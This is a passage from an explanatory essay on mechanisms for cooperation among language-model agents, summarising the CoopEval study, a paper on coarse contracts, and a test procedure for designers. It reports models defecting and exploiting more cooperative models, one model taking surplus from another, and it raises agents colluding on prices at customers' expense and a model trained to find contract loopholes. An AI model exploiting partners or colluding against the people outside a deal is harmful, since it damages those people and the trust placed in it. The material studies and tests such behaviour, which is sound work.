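Programs like these have to be built for one mechanism at a time, so it is hard to tell whether the same agent does better with contracts or with another mechanism. A language model can read the rules of any game, which allowed *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) to compare several mechanisms on the same six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points.

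The models played four small games:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2.
- In the Public Goods game, three players each decide whether to put 1 into a pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally, so a player who contributes 1 gets back only 0.5 of it.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Both do well at 5, but each gains by undercutting the other.
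- In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to entrust another 4 to a partner, who quadruples whatever he holds. The partner decides whether to share the proceeds. Trust and sharing give them 10 each, but a partner who keeps everything gets 20.

Tewolde and colleagues paired every model with every other. They scored the results on a scale where 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates:

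| Mechanism | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | GPT-4o, −13% | GPT-5.2, 14% |
| Reputation, with partners' own partners | 23% | Gemini without reasoning, 9% | Qwen3-30B, 32% |
| Reputation, simple version | 32% | Gemini without reasoning, 20% | Qwen3-30B, 40% |
| Repetition | 59% | GPT-4o, 50% | Gemini without reasoning, 65% |
| Mediation | 70% | GPT-4o, 24% | Gemini with reasoning, 87% |
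| Contracts | 80% | GPT-4o, 45% | Gemini without reasoning, 114% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the others took advantage of it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation, but point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four. The theory therefore does not predict scores as different as 23% and 80%.

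### Why reputation did so badly

Under repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and they see what happened in the last three rounds. A player who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 once, but loses 1 in each later round if the other player never cooperates again. There are four later rounds on average, so cooperation should be easy to sustain.

Under the reputation mechanism, players change partners every round and see their new partner's record. In the fuller version, they also see the records of the players that partner has met. The models cooperated less when they had this extra information, even though it should help by showing whether someone defected against an innocent player or punished a guilty one.

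The models also failed to reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. In the Public Goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, all the models except the two Gemini models defected in at least half of their opening moves, which gave many players bad records from the start.

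Under reputation, the models cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, although this should weaken the incentive to cooperate. They also cooperated more when shown fewer past rounds, so they weren't following the strategies in the proof. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that language models may have trouble using a long history.

### Letting a mediator act

A *mediator* is a third party that players can ask to choose their actions for them. Everyone knows in advance what it will do, depending on who delegates. In the river example, a mediator could announce that it will clean all three farms' stretches if all three delegate, and otherwise leave the delegating farms' stretches dirty.

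If both neighbours delegate, a farm gets 6 by delegating too and 0 by staying out, because the mediator then cleans nothing. If either neighbour stays out, delegating leaves the farm's own stretch dirty, which is what the farm would have chosen anyway. So delegating is never worse than staying out. Unlike a contract, delegation requires no payments, so it works for farms with no cash. But the mediator needs real control over the work, which people may be reluctant to give it.

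In CoopEval, the models designed the mediator themselves. Each model proposed a plan, the players voted for every plan they approved of, and the plan with the most votes won. In the Trust Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, 80% to 89% of the proposed plans made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, where GPT-4o often wrote plans that didn't work.

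GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, so even a good plan didn't always help. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice but then picked its action at random to "stay unpredictable".

### How the models wrote contracts

The models proposed and approved contracts in the same way, and then each player decided whether to accept the winning contract. One refusal cancelled it, so the players could have ended up rejecting everything, as farms 2 and 3 did. The theory fails to rule this out, but it rarely happened with these models. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and the players all accepted the winning contract even more often.

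The models had more trouble writing a contract that worked. In the Public Goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, compared with 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, only 50% to 67% of most models' contracts met the weaker condition of making cooperation an equilibrium, although 83% of Claude's did.

The size of the necessary penalty probably explains part of this difference. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma always gains 1 by defecting, and a player in the Public Goods game always gains 0.5, so one fixed penalty is enough in each game. In the Trust Game, the partner gains 10 by keeping the proceeds if the investor trusted him with everything, but only 2 if she didn't. A penalty of 5 works when the gain is 2, but when the gain is 10, the partner can pay it and still have 15 instead of 10.

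Contracts also moved points from some models to others, which the average score of 80% doesn't show. Gemini without reasoning scored 114%, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored only 56%. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude could be "overly nice".

As a check, Tewolde and colleagues included a Stag Hunt, in which cooperation is already an equilibrium and players only have to trust each other to choose it. Contracts were the only mechanism that didn't solve this game for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The extra steps of contracting may have made an easy game harder for weaker models.

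### When successful models spread

People who choose an AI agent will tend to pick one that earns more. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let the share of each grow or shrink according to its payoffs, over 1,000 steps. They did this for every mechanism except reputation:

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
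| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection removes the few models that cooperate when there is no mechanism, but once a mechanism is added, it removes the models that defect by mistake or fail to use the mechanism. A model's early success may not last. In the Public Goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff in the mixed population but finished second from last, because it did worse as the other models' shares changed.

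This result is encouraging for designers who worry that competition will destroy cooperation. But no model learned during the simulation. Selection only changed the proportions of six fixed models, none of which had been trained to exploit these rules. The result might be different if a company added a seventh model trained to find loopholes in contracts.

### How far the results reach

Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models, game and mechanism three times, which is too few to tell us much about any particular pair of models. A pair that cooperated only half the time would still cooperate in all three runs one time in eight. The averages are much more reliable because they rest on more than 50,000 decisions. The developers have since released stronger models.

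The largest game had only 16 possible outcomes, so a model could work out a contract's effect on each of them. Every player knew everyone's payoffs, and the computer recorded every action and always made the payments. Contracts between companies have none of these advantages. The researchers hid the names of the games and actions, but the models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because they had seen it so often in training.

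### When a contract can't describe the situation

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts whose terms can't vary between situations that call for different actions. Suppose there is a flood one year in five, and cleaning a riverbed during a flood stirs up mud. In a flood year, the farm that cleans still pays 6 and gains 4, but each neighbour loses 3 instead of gaining 4. Cleaning a stretch therefore adds 6 to welfare in a normal year and subtracts 8 in a flood year.

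If the fine can depend on cleaning but not on floods, no fine works in both normal and flood years, because a farm saves 2 by not cleaning in either kind of year. A fine above 2 makes all three farms clean every year, for an average welfare of 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 24 = 9.6. With a smaller fine, no farm ever cleans. Cleaning only in normal years would be best, with an average welfare of 14.4.

Farms that cared about one another could follow the best plan without a contract. Huang and colleagues model such *prosocial* agents by adding λ times total welfare to each agent's own payoff. In a normal year, cleaning changes this sum by −2 + 6λ, so a farm cleans if λ is above one third. In a flood year, cleaning changes it by −2 − 8λ, so a farm never cleans.

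They prove that when contracts are this coarse, no mechanism can avoid a loss among self-interested agents. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the theorem assumes that in some situations no efficient choice is an equilibrium under the mechanism, and the loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often contracts are that coarse. The loss disappears if the farms can add "except during a flood" to their contract and someone can verify that there is a flood.

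Huang and colleagues ran simulations in which language models managed a shared resource. Whatever kind of contract they had, prosocial agents earned more in total than selfish ones, used the resource less heavily and kept it going longer. Contracts written by the models were better than no contract but fell well short of the best possible one. However, selfish agents can easily exploit prosocial ones, so anyone who relies on prosocial agents needs a way to check which kind they are dealing with.

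### A test procedure

Before using a mechanism, a designer could test it on software as follows, taking the fine of 3 on the river as an example.

1. **Set the scale.** Work out welfare when nobody cooperates and when everyone does, which is 0 and 18 for the three farms. Then run the agents without the mechanism. If they already reach 15, the mechanism can take credit for at most 3.

2. **Vary the starting point.** Start some runs with everyone cleaning and others with nobody cleaning. If the results depend on the start, the mechanism has a bad equilibrium that real agents may fall into, as with the bonus for a clean river.

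3. **Mix the agents.** Agents that cooperate only with copies of themselves may have learned one another's habits instead of responding to the incentives. Test them with different models, including weak ones, and then let the more successful types spread.

4. **Train an opponent.** Hold the other agents fixed and train one to earn as much as it can. If it finds a way to get 7 instead of 6, the agents were not in equilibrium, however stable they looked.

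5. **Weaken enforcement.** If an inspector catches a dirty farm with probability q, the fine should work only while 3q is above 2. Lower q and see where cleaning stops. If it stops well before q reaches two thirds, the agents don't understand the contract. If it continues far below that point, something other than the fine is keeping them honest, and it may not last.

6. **Change the wording.** Rename the actions, reorder them and multiply every payoff by ten. None of this changes the incentives, so a large change in behaviour is a warning. Wording made a large difference to Fish and colleagues' bidding agents, so a test of an auction should give the same costs to the same models under several wordings, in both sealed and clock formats, and count how often the cheapest bidder loses.

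7. **See who gains.** Record each agent's payoff as well as the total. One agent may be taking the whole surplus, as the proposer does in theory. Include the people outside the game too, because agents that cooperate in setting prices do so at their customers' expense.

8. **Run it often enough.** If 59 independent runs all succeed, the designer can be 95% confident that the mechanism fails less than 5% of the time under those conditions. Three successful runs leave room for a failure rate of more than 60%.
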